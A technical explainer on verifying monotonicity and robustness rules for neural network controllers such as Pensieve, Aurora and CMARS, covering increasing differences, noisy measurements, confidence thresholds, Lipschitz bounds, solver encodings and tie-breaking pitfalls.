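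A simple example is Q(x, a) = xa − a²/2. When a′ > a, switching from a to a′ changes Q by x(a′ − a) − (a′² − a²)/2, which grows with x. Q is largest at a = x, so the best action increases with the state. If actions must be whole numbers, moving from action 2 to action 3 adds x − 2.5 to Q, which is a loss when x is 2 and a gain when x is 3.

Since Q includes future rewards, the condition depends on how actions affect later states. Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Interval Dominance based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process*, lists four textbook requirements that together guarantee it:

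- The immediate reward rises with the state, whichever action the controller takes.
- A higher state makes high states more likely at the next step.
- The immediate reward has increasing differences.
- The effect of a higher action on the chance of reaching high states grows with the state.

The proof relies on the fact that a sum of functions with increasing differences also has increasing differences. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) uses this fact to combine the immediate reward with the value of future states.

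In inventory control, for example, a shop's best policy under standard cost assumptions is to order enough to bring its stock up to a fixed level, so it orders less when it has more on the shelf. In a classic queueing problem, a slow second server should take jobs only once the queue reaches a certain length. Both are threshold policies. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, points out that an increasing policy with two actions must be a step function, so it is enough to find where the step occurs. By the same logic, if Pensieve's bitrate rises with throughput while everything else is fixed, at most five thresholds describe its response.

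Increasing differences are sufficient but not necessary for the best policy to be increasing, so an engineer who finds that they fail cannot conclude that the monotonicity rule is wrong. In one of Krishnamurthy's examples, with 201 states and three actions, the best policy is increasing even though the difference in Q between actions 3 and 1 changes sign three times. These sign changes don't affect the best policy in states where action 2 is better than both. Krishnamurthy therefore uses a weaker condition that compares only neighbouring actions.

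Most of the rules for the three controllers fit the logic of increasing differences. For instance, higher throughput makes a high bitrate less likely to interrupt playback, so the benefit of choosing the higher bitrate grows. However, the rules do not rest on a proof that the best policy is monotone.

Channel compensation is less certain, because whether it is right depends on the reward as well as on the radio signal. Suppose a slice needs 12 megabits per second and the network has 30 blocks. If each block carries 0.5 megabits per second, the slice needs 24 blocks. At 0.4, it needs all 30. At 0.3, it would need 40, so the operator cannot keep its promise. If the penalty for a broken promise is the same however large the shortfall, the best allocation drops from 30 blocks to none, because any blocks given to the slice are wasted. If the penalty grows with the shortfall, extra blocks may still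 be worthwhile and the rule may hold.

How much of a connection's capacity a policy uses can also depend on the reward. With a reward that strongly favours high-definition video, Pensieve learned to fill its buffer at 300 kilobits per second and then jump to 1850. This strategy is pointless on a connection too slow ever to reach high definition, so if the reward for 750 is slightly above the reward for 300, the best choice there may be 750. The faster connection would then temporarily get the lower bitrate while it fills its buffer for high definition.

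### Measurements that mislead

Topkis's theorem applies to the actual state of the system, but a controller often sees only measurements. For example, Jay and colleagues note that a sender cannot observe the capacity of the link. The controller then has to infer the hidden state. Krishnamurthy's tutorial represents what the controller has inferred as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state and is updated after each measurement. Before proving that the best action rises with the belief, one must show that the update is also monotone.

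A rule about a measured feature therefore depends on two assumptions: that the best action rises with the hidden state, and that a higher measurement is evidence of a higher state. The second assumption can fail even when the first holds.

Packet loss is a good example because it often means that a link is congested, but wireless links also lose packets at random. *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) describes handling these random losses, which can occur even on an underused network, as the main challenge for Aurora. Jay and colleagues tested a learned controller on a link of 30 megabits per second that randomly dropped 1% of packets. The standard algorithm, TCP CUBIC, cut its rate after every loss and left much of the link unused. The learned controller often raised its rate after random losses but avoided doing so when congestion was the cause. It could tell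 them apart because only congestion losses increase with the sending rate.

The ack-driven rule compares two possible inputs at the same moment, so a policy can raise its rate during losses and still satisfy the rule if it speeds up equally in both cases. However, the history of acknowledged shares may give Aurora a reason to break the rule. If the last three shares, from oldest to newest, are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, the steady 1% loss suggests random noise, so Aurora may reasonably speed up. If they are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, the loss has only just begun and may be an early sign of congestion, so slowing down may be reasonable.

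The second history is the same as the first except that two shares are 0.01 higher, which is within the slack. The rule forbids a clear switch from speeding up to slowing down between these inputs, although fewer packets were lost in the history that gives more reason for caution. A solver could report this pair as a counterexample even if the policy had learned to distinguish the two kinds of loss correctly.

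The same problem affects any policy that follows a trend. Suppose a controller predicts the next throughput by extending the line through the last two readings, T₂ (older) and T₁ (newer). Its forecast is 2T₁ − T₂, which falls when the older reading rises. If the readings are 3 and then 4 megabits per second, the forecast is 5 and the controller can choose 4300 kilobits per second. If both readings are 4, the forecast is 4, so it should choose 2850. Raising the older reading therefore lowers the sensible bitrate by one level, which would break a rule without a tolerance but pass the one in the diffRL study.

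Trends in the input history matter in practice. In tests by Jay and colleagues, a version of Aurora that saw only the latest interval did not learn a comparable policy in the training time available. A better rule for such controllers might cover only changes that raise the latest reading alone or raise the whole history by the same amount. In the example, either change increases the forecast. Bounds on the slack can limit the change to a single reading, and an additional linear constraint can make all the changes equal.

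A different difficulty with Pensieve's capacity-utilisation rule is that it leaves download time unchanged, so the second input describes a larger segment as well as a faster connection. For a 2-second download at 3.7 megabits per second, a 10% rise in throughput implies a segment of 8.14 megabits instead of 7.4.

Such a pair may be possible, since scenes with a lot of movement can produce larger segments at the same nominal bitrate. But if one large segment suggests the next will also be large, a lower bitrate could be sensible. The slack of 0.01 limits this effect only when throughput is high. If throughput is scaled from 0 to 1, an increase of 0.01 implies a segment 2% larger at a throughput of 0.5 and 50% larger at 0.02.

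### Excluding misleading pairs

Zangooei and colleagues reply that an engineer can exclude unrealistic or harmless counterexamples by narrowing the ranges or adding constraints. This is necessary only when the solver finds a violation, since a proof that covers extra inputs still holds for the relevant ones.

One drawback of the remedy is that some relations are hard to express. If a solver cannot handle the exact relation between throughput and download time, an engineer could instead let download time fall by any amount up to some limit. This would remove none of the false alarms, because it still allows the original pairs, in which download time does not change. If the limit is high enough, though, a proof would cover every realistic pair.

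Excluding trends creates more work for the solver. Let x₁ be the latest of k bandwidth readings and xₖ the oldest. To remove the histories that rose steadily until the latest reading, Zangooei and colleagues require:

xₖ ≥ xₖ₋₁ or xₖ₋₁ ≥ xₖ₋₂ or … or x₃ ≥ x₂

At least one earlier reading must then be no higher than the one before it, which gives six alternatives when there are eight readings. A solver that cannot handle "or" directly would need a separate query for each alternative, so the six queries for Pensieve's capacity-utilisation rule would become 36. The remaining inputs also no longer form a box, so even with no tolerance, the argument that small steps add up may fail where a step enters the excluded region.

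The constraint also excludes more than the harmless cases. It does not involve x₁, the latest reading, so it excludes every history in which the earlier readings rose steadily, whether x₁ dipped slightly, continued to rise or collapsed to almost zero. If the policy raised its sending rate after such a collapse, the check would not detect this.

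## Robustness

A robustness rule limits how far the decision may move when every input can change slightly in either direction. It is easier to write than a monotonicity rule, which covers input changes in a chosen direction, because it does not require knowing which direction is right.

### One input or every input

Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one chosen input x₀. With a tolerance of d, the rule is:

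∀s with ‖s‖∞ ≤ ε: |π(x₀ + s) − π(x₀)| ≤ d

The L∞ norm ‖s‖∞ is the largest change in any single feature, so all features can change at once, each by up to ε. Global robustness applies the same limit around every input in the operational range X:

∀x ∈ X, ∀s with ‖s‖∞ ≤ ε: |π(x + s) − π(x)| ≤ d

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar surroundings should not lead to drastically different control actions. Under the local rule, only one input varies and the action at x₀ is known, whereas the global rule lets both inputs vary, so the solver has to reason about two unknown decisions.

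For Pensieve and CMARS, the diffRL study checks global robustness with the same ε and permitted changes as for monotonicity. The robustness rule covers every pair of inputs that a monotonicity rule covers. A policy that satisfies the robustness rule therefore satisfies the monotonicity rules with the same ε and tolerance, but the reverse is not true.

### Noise and adversaries

The change s can represent random measurement noise or a change that an adversary picks to cause the worst decision. Zangooei and colleagues mention both. An adversary might, for example, slightly alter an input to obtain a disproportionate share of a network's resources.

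The formula treats noise and adversarial changes alike because it covers every s within the bound. This can be too strict for noise. Suppose Aurora makes a bad decision only if each of its nine features shifts in one particular direction. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, noise causes a bad decision once in 512 decisions on average, whereas an adversary could cause one every time.

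The formula can also be too lenient, because real noise may exceed ε. If each feature's error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.005, a single error stays within 0.01 about 95% of the time, but all nine do so only 66% of the time. Doubling ε to 0.02 raises the probability for all nine to more than 99.9%. A limit on the probability of a bad decision often suits noise better. Marzari and colleagues describe PT-LiRPA, a recent method that computes such limits without assuming a specific noise model.

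A small difference between two inputs can be a measurement error or a real difference. The right action is the same for both inputs if only the measurement is wrong, but the right actions may differ if throughput really differs by 1%.

### Decisions and rewards

A changed decision matters only if it affects the outcome. Switching from 2850 to 1850 kilobits per second for one segment costs a viewer little. Another line of research therefore examines how much reward a policy can lose when someone tampers with its observations. If δₜ is the change to the observation at step t, the worst case is:

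min over δ of E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where aₜ = π(sₜ + δₜ)

The policy sees sₜ + δₜ, but the true state is still sₜ.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews research on attacks that alter an agent's observations. Studies from 2017 showed that small changes to observations could mislead trained agents. Some researchers responded by training agents on altered observations, and others designed new attacks against those defences. Certificates are meant to end this cycle of attacks and defences by proving a lower bound on the reward under any attack of limited size. An early method, CARRL (2020), computes the lowest value each action could have if the true state is within ε of the observed one, and picks the action with the highest such value.

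Several later methods use randomised smoothing, which adds normally distributed noise to the observation before each decision. An attacker who shifts the observation then moves only the centre of the noisy observation's distribution. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the shift has Euclidean length r, the probability of any event changes by at most 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, its expected value can fall by at most the same amount. Kumar and colleagues (2021) extended the method to whole episodes by showing that, in the worst case, the attacker uses the entire allowed shift on the first step.

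These guarantees weaken quickly if the attacker can act at every step. Suppose σ is 0.05 and an attacker shifts all 19 of CMARS's features by 0.01. The shift has length 0.01 × √19 ≈ 0.044, so altering a single observation could reduce the reward by up to 34% of its range. A hundred such shifts have a combined length of 0.44, for which the formula allows a loss of more than 99.9% of the range.

Li and colleagues extended the certificates to objectives that penalise variable rewards. In two standard simulated tasks and a machine-replacement problem, training agents to avoid risk generally raised the guaranteed reward, but too much caution lowered it again. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) addresses the reverse problem of finding the largest error in the observation model that keeps the loss within a given limit.

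Reward certificates require a simulator or a model of the environment. The certificate by Li and colleagues also applies only to the policy with added noise, and it holds with 99% confidence because it relies on sampled episodes. The diffRL check examines the original network without an environment and can return a specific pair of inputs. However, it does not measure reward, and permitted changes may still do harm if they recur at every step.

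### Why every policy switches somewhere

Boetius and Leue's argument about small steps implies that a policy can satisfy the rule with d = 0 on a connected range, such as a box with an interval for each feature, only if it chooses the same action throughout that range.

A simple bisection search finds a violation without a solver. It starts with an input p at which Pensieve chooses 300 kilobits per second and an input q at which it chooses 4300. The action at the midpoint must differ from the action at p, at q or at both, so at least one half of the segment between p and q has ends with different actions. The search keeps such a half and repeats. If p and q are at most 1 apart in every feature, 20 repetitions produce two inputs that have different actions and are less than a millionth apart in every feature. Enough repetitions will produce a violation for any ε.

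Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, therefore call this rule unsatisfiable for any non-trivial classifier. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) allows an artificial exception, in which two classes tie throughout a strip of width ε between their regions. A deployed policy still has to break the tie, and if it always picks the lower action, for instance, the switch between actions reappears at one edge of the strip.

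A positive tolerance makes the rule satisfiable. Let Rₐ be the set of inputs at which action a has the highest logit, including ties. Because the logits are continuous and the input range is a closed box, any two of these regions either share a point or have a gap between them. If the regions of two actions more than d levels apart share a point, the rule fails for every positive ε. If they are separated by a gap g, no input change smaller than g can lead from one to the other. For small enough ε, global robustness therefore requires only that no two actions more than d levels apart share a decision boundary.

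A shared boundary is how a minute change in input can cause a huge jump. Suppose a policy has three bitrates and its logits depend on throughput t as follows:

- lowest bitrate: 1 − t
- middle bitrate: 0.4
- highest bitrate: t

At t = 0.499 the policy chooses the lowest bitrate, and at t = 0.501 it chooses the highest. No logit changes by more than 0.002 between these points, and the policy never chooses the middle bitrate. If the middle logit were 0.6, the policy would choose the middle bitrate for t between 0.4 and 0.6, so t would have to change by at least 0.2 to switch the choice from lowest to highest.

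A standard output layer has a separate neuron for each action and does not encode the actions' order, so a gradual change in input can move the policy from a low action to a high one without selecting those in between. Trained networks do skip levels. For example, Pensieve rarely selected the bitrate of 1200 kilobits per second, and in the diffRL study an input change of 0.001 moved one CMARS policy from 3 resource units to 29.

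With a limit of two levels, Pensieve must pass through at least two intermediate bitrates on any path from the lowest to the highest, and each must cover a stretch of more than 0.01. This is reasonable if the reward rises smoothly with picture quality, but some rewards favour a jump. With the reward for high-definition video, for example, Pensieve jumped from 300 kilobits per second to 1850, three levels higher. If the switch depends on the amount of buffered video, two almost equal amounts lead to bitrates three levels apart, which a solver would report as a violation even though the strategy suits the reward.

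### Exempting uncertain decisions

Another way to make the rule satisfiable is to apply it only where the network is confident. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, define confidence as the highest softmax probability. For a threshold κ, their rule is:

∀x, x′ with |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i: if conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′)

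At a decision boundary the two highest logits are equal, so neither probability can exceed 0.5. A confidence threshold κ of 0.5 or more therefore exempts the boundary from the robustness requirement. To meet the requirement, the policy must have confidence of κ or below at every input within ε of the boundary.

The 2026 paper relaxes the rule further by applying it only if both inputs are above the confidence threshold. In its example, two classes have logits x and 0, so the boundary is at x = 0 and confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is more than ln 3 ≈ 1.10 away from it. With ε = 1.5, the original rule fails because x = 1.1 and x = −0.4 belong to different classes and the first has a confidence just above 0.75. The relaxed rule does not apply to this pair because the second input has a confidence of only 0.60. It holds for all inputs because confident inputs from different classes are more than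 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20 apart, which is greater than ε.

The 2024 experiments used four small networks that classify loan applicants, incomes, law students and criminal defendants. For the loan network, the team tested distances from 0.001 to 1.0 and found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 but proved robustness above 0.75. The team proved the other three networks robust at thresholds above 0.5, with each proof taking 50 seconds or less.

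These results may be weaker than they look. Athavale and colleagues describe the loan network as robust for all input distances at a confidence threshold of 0.75. If the largest distance tested spans the full range of every feature, a single input with confidence above 0.75 would require every other input to be in the same class. Counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses both classes, so in that case no input has a confidence above 0.75 and the proof applies to no inputs.

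A threshold of 0.5 raises a different problem because it exempts only exact ties in networks with two outputs, such as those for incomes and law students. By the switching argument, such a network that passes at exactly 0.5 never changes its answer in response to a continuous feature.

Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass without being robust, but argue that such a network is undesirable even if it is accurate. Their method also approximates softmax, with a maximum error of about (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², which grows with the number of outputs n. This is 0.17 for three outputs, 0.38 for Pensieve's six and 0.58 for CMARS's 15. To certify a confidence threshold, the method checks that threshold minus the error, and its guarantee requires an approximate confidence above 0.5. It can therefore certify only thresholds above roughly 0.89 for Pensieve and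 none for CMARS.

The newer tool, TwoSafe, uses a tighter approximation and handles larger networks. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues tested it on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, using ε = 0.001 and a two-hour limit. They proved the original rule at a threshold of 0.7 in 6,742 seconds. At 0.6, the check of the original rule timed out, but the relaxed rule passed in 6,914 seconds. For a network with 561 inputs that recognises human activities, the relaxed rule with ε = 0.01 held at a threshold of 0.9 but failed at 0.6.

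Exempting low-confidence inputs from the robustness check suits controllers less well than classifiers. An image classifier can refer uncertain cases to a person, but Pensieve must choose a bitrate for the next video segment even when its logits are nearly equal. The exemption also removes the inputs nearest the decision boundary, where the smallest changes can make the bitrate jump. A tolerance keeps those inputs in the check and ignores only small jumps in bitrate. Moreover, a policy's softmax output is the probability that the agent would sample an action during training, not the probability that the action is right.

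### Bounds on the logits

A function f has Lipschitz constant K if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of inputs. If a logit has constant K, changing the input by ε changes the logit by at most Kε.

A Lipschitz bound on the logits does not limit how much the action can change. In the example with three bitrates, every logit has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, yet a change of 0.002 in throughput switches the policy from the lowest bitrate to the highest. Zangooei and colleagues therefore argue that global Lipschitz bounds on the outputs do not directly describe the stability of a discrete policy.

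A guarantee also needs a margin between the logits. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a Lipschitz constant Kₐᵦ for the difference between the logits of classes a and b. If a's logit exceeds b's by more than Kₐᵦε at some input, it also exceeds b's at every input within distance ε. The margin shrinks to zero at a decision boundary, so the networks have an extra output, "abstain", for inputs where the margin is too small.

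A controller cannot abstain, but a weaker condition is sufficient if its action may change by up to d levels. Wherever action a has the highest score, the gap between its score and that of any action b more than d levels away must be greater than Kₐᵦε. A single step then cannot change the action by more than d levels, and checking the condition requires only one copy of the network.

However, the condition is conservative. Suppose the middle logit in the example is 0.6 and the rule permits a change of one level. Wherever the lowest bitrate wins, its logit exceeds that of the highest by at least 0.2, and the difference between the two logits has Lipschitz constant 2. The same holds with the two bitrates swapped, so the condition guarantees robustness only for ε below 0.1, although the regions where the two bitrates win are 0.2 apart.

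The constants must also be true upper bounds. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) notes that earlier certification programs often relied on approximations that do not guarantee upper bounds, and demonstrates that an attacker could exploit this unsoundness in some circumstances.

### Randomised actions

Aurora's output is continuous, so a Lipschitz bound applies to it directly. Under Aurora's robustness rule, no change of up to ε = 0.01 in each of the nine features may move the mean from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25, or the other way round. A Lipschitz constant below 50 for the mean is enough to satisfy this rule, because the mean can then move by less than 0.5.

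The action that the controller draws is positive with probability Φ(m/σ), where m is the mean and σ = 0.5. For independent draws, the chance of a reversal at the threshold is the square of this probability at m = σ/2:

Φ(0.5)² ≈ 0.48

Zangooei and colleagues' figure of about 40% would correspond to means of about ±0.17. The chance would be 38% if both decisions used the same random draw, but they assume independence in their derivation.

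Much of this disagreement comes from sampling. Two independent draws have opposite signs 43% of the time when both means are 0.25, and 57% of the time when the means are 0.25 and −0.25. A violation at the threshold therefore raises the rate of disagreement by only about 15 percentage points.

The rule also does not distinguish likely reversals from unlikely ones. It permits a fall from 1 to −0.2, in which the action changes from positive to negative with 64% probability.

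Limiting the change in the mean would give a clearer guarantee. Because σ is fixed, the formula from randomised smoothing applies here too. If the means differ by at most d, the probability of any event changes by at most 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1. With d = 0.1, this is 8 percentage points, so a 69% chance of a positive action could not fall below 61%. For policies that also output the standard deviation, limiting the change in the mean is not enough, since two inputs could produce the same mean but very different spreads.

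Any such rule constrains the distribution but leaves individual actions random. At a mean of 0.25, the middle 95% of draws fall between −0.73 and 1.23, which change the sending rate by −1.8% to +3.1%. If the controller applied the mean instead of sampling, the rule would constrain the action it takes.

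## How a solver compares two decisions of one network

A verification tool can check a monotonicity or robustness rule by joining two copies of the network and searching for related inputs that lead to a forbidden pair of actions. The main difficulty is expressing the argmax. In 2023, Zangooei and colleagues encoded it with integer variables. The diffRL study avoids those variables by splitting each rule into many smaller queries.

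### Two copies with linked inputs

The two copies of the network have the same weights, but each has its own variables for its neurons' values. The first copy receives x and the second receives x + s. The solver can choose any x in the operational range and any s that the rule allows.

Computer scientists call this construction self-composition. Athavale and colleagues, who used it to check classifiers with Marabou, call the combined network a product network. Doubling the ReLUs squares the limit on the number of activation patterns, from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹²⁸ for the smaller CMARS network. However, when s is small, most neurons receive nearly the same value in both copies, so most of these patterns cannot occur, and a solver that can exploit this similarity has far fewer patterns to check.

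The encodings also differ at the edges of the operational range. In the published diffRL formula, x must lie in the range but x + s need not. If the range for Aurora's share of acknowledged packets ends at 1, for instance, the second copy can receive the impossible value 1.01. Fukuda and colleagues require both inputs to lie in the range, and Boetius and Leue move any component of x + s that leaves the range back to the range's edge. The diffRL formula is the strictest of the three because its proofs also cover some pairs that cannot occur, so an engineer should check whether a counterexample near the edge is realistic.

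### Turning the argmax into constraints

The 2023 encoding is a mixed-integer linear program, which consists of linear constraints on variables, some of which must be whole numbers. Let v be the input to a ReLU and r its output. The encoding adds a variable p and a binary variable z, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

- r − p = v, with r ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0
- if z = 1, then p = 0
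- if z = 0, then r = 0

If v is 4, z must be 1 and r is 4, because z = 0 would require p to be −4. If v is −3, z must be 0 and r is 0, because z = 1 would require r to be −3.

The argmax takes more variables. Suppose the network has n logits, L₁ to Lₙ, all between −M and M. The encoding adds a number m for the highest logit, a binary variable qᵢ for each action and a whole number t for the selected action:

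- m ≥ Lᵢ for every i
- m ≤ Lᵢ + 2M(1 − qᵢ) for every i
- q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ = 1
- t = 1·q₁ + 2·q₂ + … + n·qₙ

Exactly one q equals 1. For that action, the second line becomes m ≤ Lᵢ, so its logit must be the highest. For every other action, the second line adds 2M to the logit, which makes the limit too high to matter. If the logits are 2, 5 and 1 and M = 10, setting q₂ to 1 gives m = 5 and t = 2. Setting q₁ to 1 is impossible because m would have to be at most 2 and at least 5.

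Each copy of the network has its own t, where t₁ is the action at x and t₂ is the action at x + s. A forbidden drop of three or more levels is then a single linear constraint, t₁ − t₂ ≥ 3, so one query covers the whole rule.

The encoding needs many binary variables. For a CMARS network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons and 30 actions, two copies need 64 binary variables for the ReLUs and 60 for the argmax. A solver usually starts by letting binary variables take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, and then fixes them one by one. For the argmax, the fractional version gives little information. With the logits 2, 5 and 1, the values q₁ = 0.85 and q₂ = 0.15 satisfy every constraint, because 2 + 20 × 0.15 = 5. They give t = 1.15, which is close to action 1 even though action 2 has a much higher logit. The solver has to fix many of the q variables before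 t is a useful indication of the chosen action.

Zangooei and colleagues also could not pass the binary and integer variables to Marabou or CROWN, specialised verifiers whose interfaces did not support them. They used Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation solver, whose queries took 0.87 seconds with two hidden layers of 32 neurons but could take hours with larger layers. The slowdown came from adding hidden neurons, so the argmax variables cannot be its only cause.

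### One query for each forbidden pair

The diffRL tool asks separately about each pair of actions that the rule forbids. If action a at x and action b at x + s form a forbidden pair, the query is:

∃x ∈ X, ∃s ∈ S: Lₐ(x) ≥ Lₖ(x) and Lᵦ(x + s) ≥ Lₖ(x + s) for every action k

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". One of Pensieve's forbidden pairs is 1440p at x and 480p at x + s. The query for this pair contains five inequalities that require 1440p to have the highest logit in the first copy and five that require 480p to have the highest logit in the second. For CMARS with 30 levels, each query has 58 inequalities. All of them are linear in the logits, so a specialised verifier can handle them without supporting argmax.

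If any query has a solution, the policy violates the rule. To prove the rule, the solver must show that every query is safe. If five of Pensieve's six queries are safe and the sixth is unknown, the rule remains unproved, but the five safe results still rule out five specific drops in quality. The queries are independent, so different solvers can work on them at the same time, and a solver that fails on one pair may succeed on another.

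The number of queries follows from a short sum. Suppose there are n actions and the rule forbids any drop of d or more levels. From action d + 1, only a drop to action 1 is forbidden. From action d + 2, there are two forbidden drops, and from action n there are n − d. The total is:

1 + 2 + … + (n − d) = (n − d)(n − d + 1)/2

For Pensieve, with n = 6 and d = 3, this gives 3 × 4/2 = 6 queries. For CMARS, it gives 7 × 8/2 = 28 with 15 levels and d = 8, and 14 × 15/2 = 105 with 30 levels and d = 16. All three counts match those in the diffRL study. A robustness rule also forbids rises of d or more, which doubles the counts to 12, 56 and 210. If all 210 queries ran to the 600-second time limit, one solver running them in sequence would take 35 hours.

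Half of the robustness queries are almost redundant. If adding s to input x changes the policy's action from a to b, then subtracting s from x + s changes it from b back to a. The query for a change from a to b is therefore equivalent to the query for a change from b to a if both inputs must lie in the operational range. The two can differ in the published formula only because it allows x + s to fall outside that range. Requiring x + s to stay within the range would make 105 queries sufficient for the robustness of the larger CMARS policies.

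Other encodings make a different trade-off between the number of queries and the difficulty of each. Athavale and colleagues split their classification problem only by the class of the first input, because Marabou's constraints allow ≤, ≥ and =, but not argmax or "not equal". Boetius and Leue's construction needs only one query, because it can express the whole rule as a maximum, over all forbidden pairs, of the minimum over each pair's inequalities. For the robustness of CMARS with 30 levels, however, this query would have to combine 210 pairs, each with 58 inequalities.

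Aurora needs no decomposition because it has a single output. Each of its monotonicity rules becomes one query, and its robustness rule becomes two, one for each direction of change.

### Ties between actions

The inequalities in the query for a forbidden pair are not strict, so an action counts as the winner even if another action has the same logit. Since s can be zero, a tie can make a correct policy look faulty.

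In the earlier example, the policy's logits at throughput t are 1 − t for the lowest bitrate, 0.4 for the middle one and t for the highest. It chooses the lowest bitrate below t = 0.5 and the highest above it, so more throughput never lowers the quality. If a monotonicity rule forbids drops of two levels, the solver searches for a throughput t at which the highest bitrate has the largest logit and a slack s ≥ 0 such that the lowest bitrate has the largest logit at t + s. The first condition requires t ≥ 0.5 and the second requires t + s ≤ 0.5.

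The only solution is t = 0.5 and s = 0, where both copies receive the same input. The query allows the tie to be resolved in favour of the highest bitrate in one copy and the lowest in the other. A solver would report a violation that a deployed policy could not produce, because a fixed tie-breaking rule gives the same action for the same input.

The problem can arise wherever a policy jumps by d or more levels in the right direction. For example, the version of Pensieve that jumps from 300 to 1850 kilobits per second would, at the exact point of the jump, satisfy the query used to rule out a fall from 1850 to 300.

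Zangooei and colleagues describe their decomposition as logically exact, but it is exact only if each copy of the network may break ties independently. They give no tie-breaking rule, and their slack intervals include zero. Their software could contain a safeguard that the published formula omits, so the fault in the formula does not necessarily affect the tool or its results.

The fault also affects only verdicts that a rule is violated. Every real violation satisfies one of the queries, so a rule still holds if none of its queries can be satisfied. The fault affects robustness rules much less, because a boundary between two actions that are d or more levels apart normally violates the rule anyway. It does not affect Aurora's rules, since one mean cannot be both above 0.25 and below −0.25.

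Boetius and Leue resolve ties the other way in their robustness rule for classifiers. They treat two outputs as the same class if at least one class has the highest score in both. This avoids false alarms from identical inputs, but a proof may not rule out a violation at an exact tie.

An engineer can check each counterexample by running the policy on both of its inputs. If the policy selects allowed actions, the engineer can discard the counterexample, but the query remains open because it may have other solutions. The engineer can also require the winning logit to exceed the others by a small margin, such as 0.001, which would leave no solution in the example with three bitrates. However, the solver would then miss real violations in which the winning logit leads by less than the margin, so a "safe" verdict would be slightly weaker.

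### Three solvers on a small example

The diffRL study uses Marabou, Gurobi and Alpha-Beta-CROWN, which represent three approaches to verification. A network with one input and one ReLU is enough to show how they differ:

y = x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Up to x = 0.5, the ReLU is inactive and y equals x. Beyond that point, y equals 1 − x. Suppose y should not fall when x rises by an amount s between 0 and 0.1. This rule fails at x = 0.6 and s = 0.1, where y falls from 0.4 to 0.3. It holds for x between 0 and 0.4, because x + s then never exceeds 0.5. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the two copies at x and x + s. A query for y₂ ≤ y₁ would always have the solution s = 0, so the query here requires y₂ to be at least 0.05 below y₁.

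A crude method bounds each copy separately. For x between 0 and 0.4, y₁ lies between 0 and 0.4, and y₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. These bounds only show that y₂ − y₁ is between −0.4 and 0.5, so they don't rule out a negative difference. They don't account for both copies depending on the same x. Since both ReLUs are inactive, y₁ = x and y₂ = x + s, so the difference is exactly s and cannot be negative.

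If x can range from 0 to 1, each ReLU can be in either state, which gives four cases:

| ReLU in first copy | ReLU in second copy | y₂ − y₁ | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | s | 0 |
| Inactive | Active | 1 − 2x − s | −0.1 |
| Active | Inactive | 2x + s − 1 | 0 |
| Active | Active | −s | −0.1 |

Marabou is a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. It uses a variant of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, to find values for all neurons that satisfy the linear constraints. At first it constrains the ReLUs only loosely. In the example, it might try x = 0.2 and s = 0.1 with a ReLU output of 0.1 in the second copy. The output y would then fall from 0.2 to 0.1, as the query requires, but the correct ReLU output is zero.

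Marabou tries to repair such errors by adjusting the values. If that fails, it splits the problem into a case where the ReLU is active and a case where it is inactive. Both cases with an active second ReLU contain a real counterexample. Marabou also tightens the bounds on each variable as it works. For x between 0 and 0.4, both ReLUs must be inactive under these bounds, so Marabou needs no splits. The diffRL study runs Marabou in a mode that divides a query into independent parts and works on them in parallel. Marabou does not support the way Pensieve's network separates its input into six groups, so the study could not use it for Pensieve.

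Gurobi solves the same problem as a mixed-integer program with one binary variable per ReLU. It can search for the lowest possible value of y₂ − y₁ instead of just answering yes or no. For x between 0 and 1, letting the binary variables take fractional values allows a value of about −0.55, at x = 0.5 and s = 0.1. This is far below the true minimum of −0.1, so Gurobi has to split the problem into two smaller ones, with a binary variable fixed at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. It solves both and abandons any branch that cannot contain a better solution than the best one so far.

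The decomposition into pairs removed the argmax variables but not those for the ReLUs. Zangooei and colleagues reduce the number of ReLU variables by first computing quick bounds on every neuron. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is always negative or always positive, that ReLU needs no binary variable. In the example with x between 0 and 0.4, no binary variables remain, so the query becomes an ordinary linear program.

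Alpha-Beta-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2023, combines bound propagation with branching. It calculates bounds layer by layer, and these can be linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. For x between 0 and 0.4, the functions are x for the first output and x + s for the second, so x cancels when the tool subtracts one from the other. Where a ReLU can be in either state, the tool encloses its graph between straight lines, which makes the bounds looser. It then branches, dividing the problem into smaller parts until it has proved each part safe or found a counterexample.

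Two choices made Alpha-Beta-CROWN much more effective on the diffRL queries. It branched by dividing the input range instead of fixing the states of ReLUs, and it used the conditions on the output to tighten the bounds inside the network. Zangooei and colleagues had to extend the tool to combine the two. Dividing the input range probably helps because a cut in the range of x narrows the bounds in both copies at once, whereas fixing a ReLU directly affects only one.

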